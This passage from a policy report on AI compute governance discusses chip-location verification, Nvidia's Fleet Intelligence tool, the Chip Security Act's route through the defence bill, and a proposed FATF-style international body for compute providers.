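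A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer, so a late reply is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of smuggling. The method also depends on the key staying secret. It shows where a chip is but not who is using it, so a chip in Malaysia will pass the test even if a company in Shanghai is renting it.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already works partly on this principle. It estimates location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. The tool then covered just over 100,000 chips, while the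 five largest developers use millions.

Fleet Intelligence also monitors the chips' health (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A location check doesn't need that information. Nvidia offers the tool as a managed service, so a cautious customer would want to know which readings Nvidia receives. Detailed readings could show how busy the chips are.

| Method | What the checker learns about the owner | What the checker doesn't learn |
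|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips it has, of what type and since when | What the chips compute, and for whom |
| Visit to the site | The same, plus the layout of the building | The same, if inspectors don't log in |
| Owner's own certificate | That it says all its chips are accounted for | Almost everything else |
| Timed location check | Roughly where each chip is | Who uses it |
| Fleet Intelligence | Identity and location, and possibly chip health | Code and data |

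### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks on advanced chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

The committee's version would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. The bill lets the department choose the method. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), offered periodic site audits, certificates from American companies that all their chips were accounted for, timed location checks, or another method of the Secretary's choice.

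These options differ greatly in what they prove and disclose. A certificate would suit Microsoft or Google because it reveals almost nothing about their data centres abroad. The draft would have accepted one only if the company could verifiably show that it kept secure control of the chips. Even so, a certificate is another form of self-reporting. A location check would give the government firmer evidence with little loss of secrecy.

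Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the audits because the text calls them "periodic" and doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An owner that knows the date can prepare for the visit. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that the deadlines grew longer after the first version. The criticism of the audits is sound, and the department could address it by making the visits random when it writes the rules.

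The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga (2026) drafted similar text for the defence bill in June, beginning with an assessment of possible mechanisms. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's version was likely to include three chip bills, including this one. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October.

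Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December. According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the package within days. The Chip Security Act was not law as of 5 December 2026.

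### What chip makers object to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, but admitted that they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence three weeks later is better evidence than Foster's recollection. It shows that location checks are feasible, though not that they would withstand an owner determined to defeat them.

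Another objection is that tracking will cost American companies sales. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain whether its chips contained tracking or shutdown features, and Nvidia answered that its chips had no "kill switches" and should not have them. Customers in other countries might also prefer chips that the US government can't track.

Supporters reply that without location checks, the United States has to choose between refusing exports and tolerating smuggling. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that the checks would let companies export more chips and protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. Companies that make tracking technology, which would profit from the law, made similar arguments in a joint letter in June 2026.

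A simple timed check reveals little more than a chip's region, so the argument that it protects privacy is strong. The argument is weaker for software that also collects performance data, and for any design that could switch a chip off. Congress could settle much of the dispute by restricting the mechanism to checking location.

### Providers in other countries

If one country imposed strict checks on cloud customers, some would rent elsewhere. A training run can take place far from the people who control it, because they only need to send the data once and collect the finished model. But moving a run abroad is harder than opening a foreign bank account. Few places have tens of thousands of linked chips to spare, and a new site needs power, buildings and usually American chips. It is therefore easier to list the countries that could host a frontier run than those where people could hide money.

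The United States has used its control over chips to extend its rules abroad, most recently with the November 2026 remote-access rule and the licences it requires for chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Singapore's government responded that it was reviewing the measures, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

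It is too early to measure the effect on Southeast Asian data centres. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He didn't know whether this would reduce business or only slow it down, and worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He also said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get licences. This is one seller's view, but it suggests companies will accept tracking in return for access to chips.

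A foreign provider may also be unable to obey every government. Morgan Lewis notes that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that American export controls apply to them, and suggests asking them to share accurate information instead.

American influence is weakest inside China. Huawei and other Chinese companies make AI chips, so Chinese developers can get them without an American supplier. BIS warned in 2025 that using certain Chinese chips anywhere could violate American law, because their design or production had probably required an American licence. The warning may deter data centres in other countries, such as Malaysia, from using these chips, but it doesn't enable BIS to inspect data centres inside China. China already makes many online services check their users' real identities, so its government could probably find out who was training a large model there.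 Other countries would learn this only if China agreed to tell them.

### A Financial Action Task Force for compute

Egan and Heim proposed an international body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to deal with foreign providers. It would set a common standard for compute providers and send experts from some member countries to examine how well others applied it. It would not run inspections of its own or hold customers' files.

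For compute, the reviewers could check whether a country's law covers in-house data centres, read a sample of providers' customer files, and compare the country's chip imports with the capacity its providers had declared. They wouldn't need to know the size of any training run. The body would then publish a list of countries with serious weaknesses.

#### Why countries obey the FATF

The FATF can't fine anyone, so its influence depends on how foreign banks treat the countries it lists. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that listing reduced a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The FATF named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative in 2000 and 2001, and by 2006 it had removed all of them after they changed their laws or practices.

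Changing the law is easier than making it work. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But 97 per cent of the countries it had assessed scored only low or moderate for how well their banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. A compute body could likewise end up with good laws in every country but careless checks in many.

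#### Does AI have the same conditions?

Access to advanced chips could serve as leverage, as access to dollars does in banking. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea acted together, a listed country would struggle to obtain chips or the machines to make them. The starting group could be as small as the G7 was in 1989.

The pressure would work more slowly than it does in finance. A foreign bank can stop handling a country's payments within days, but a data centre can keep training models for years on the chips it already has. The threat matters mainly to countries that want more computing power, and it will weaken as China produces more chips of its own.

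Governments' interests also differ more over AI than over money laundering. Few governments would openly defend money laundering, and China has belonged to the FATF since 2007 even though the United States is a leading member. But many governments regard advanced AI as a source of military and economic strength. A government that wanted a national laboratory to train a model in secret would gain nothing by exposing that laboratory to foreign reviewers. Such conflicts have affected even the FATF, which suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine.

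A compute body would at least be fairer to the countries that the United States now singles out. Washington decided by itself that Malaysia and Thailand carried a high risk of diversion. With a common standard, both countries could learn what they had to improve, pass a know-your-customer law, and ask reviewers to confirm that it worked.

#### Exchanging reports across borders

Financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group, a network they founded in 1995 that now has more than 170 members. A unit that receives information needs the sender's consent to pass it on or use it for a new purpose.

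Suppose a French developer does 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in Malaysia and 5 × 10²⁵ in Canada. Neither country sees a total above 10²⁶. If each sends the French unit the company's identifier and the amount of compute used there, France can add the two amounts without either country learning about the training done in the other. The developer's own government then holds the fullest record, as Heim and colleagues suggested for customers from allied countries.

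This works only if the developer trusts its own government and if the foreign units keep their part secret. A country could meet every other membership requirement and still leak a company's training plans through weak security, so reviewers would have to test how each unit stores reports as carefully as how it collects them.
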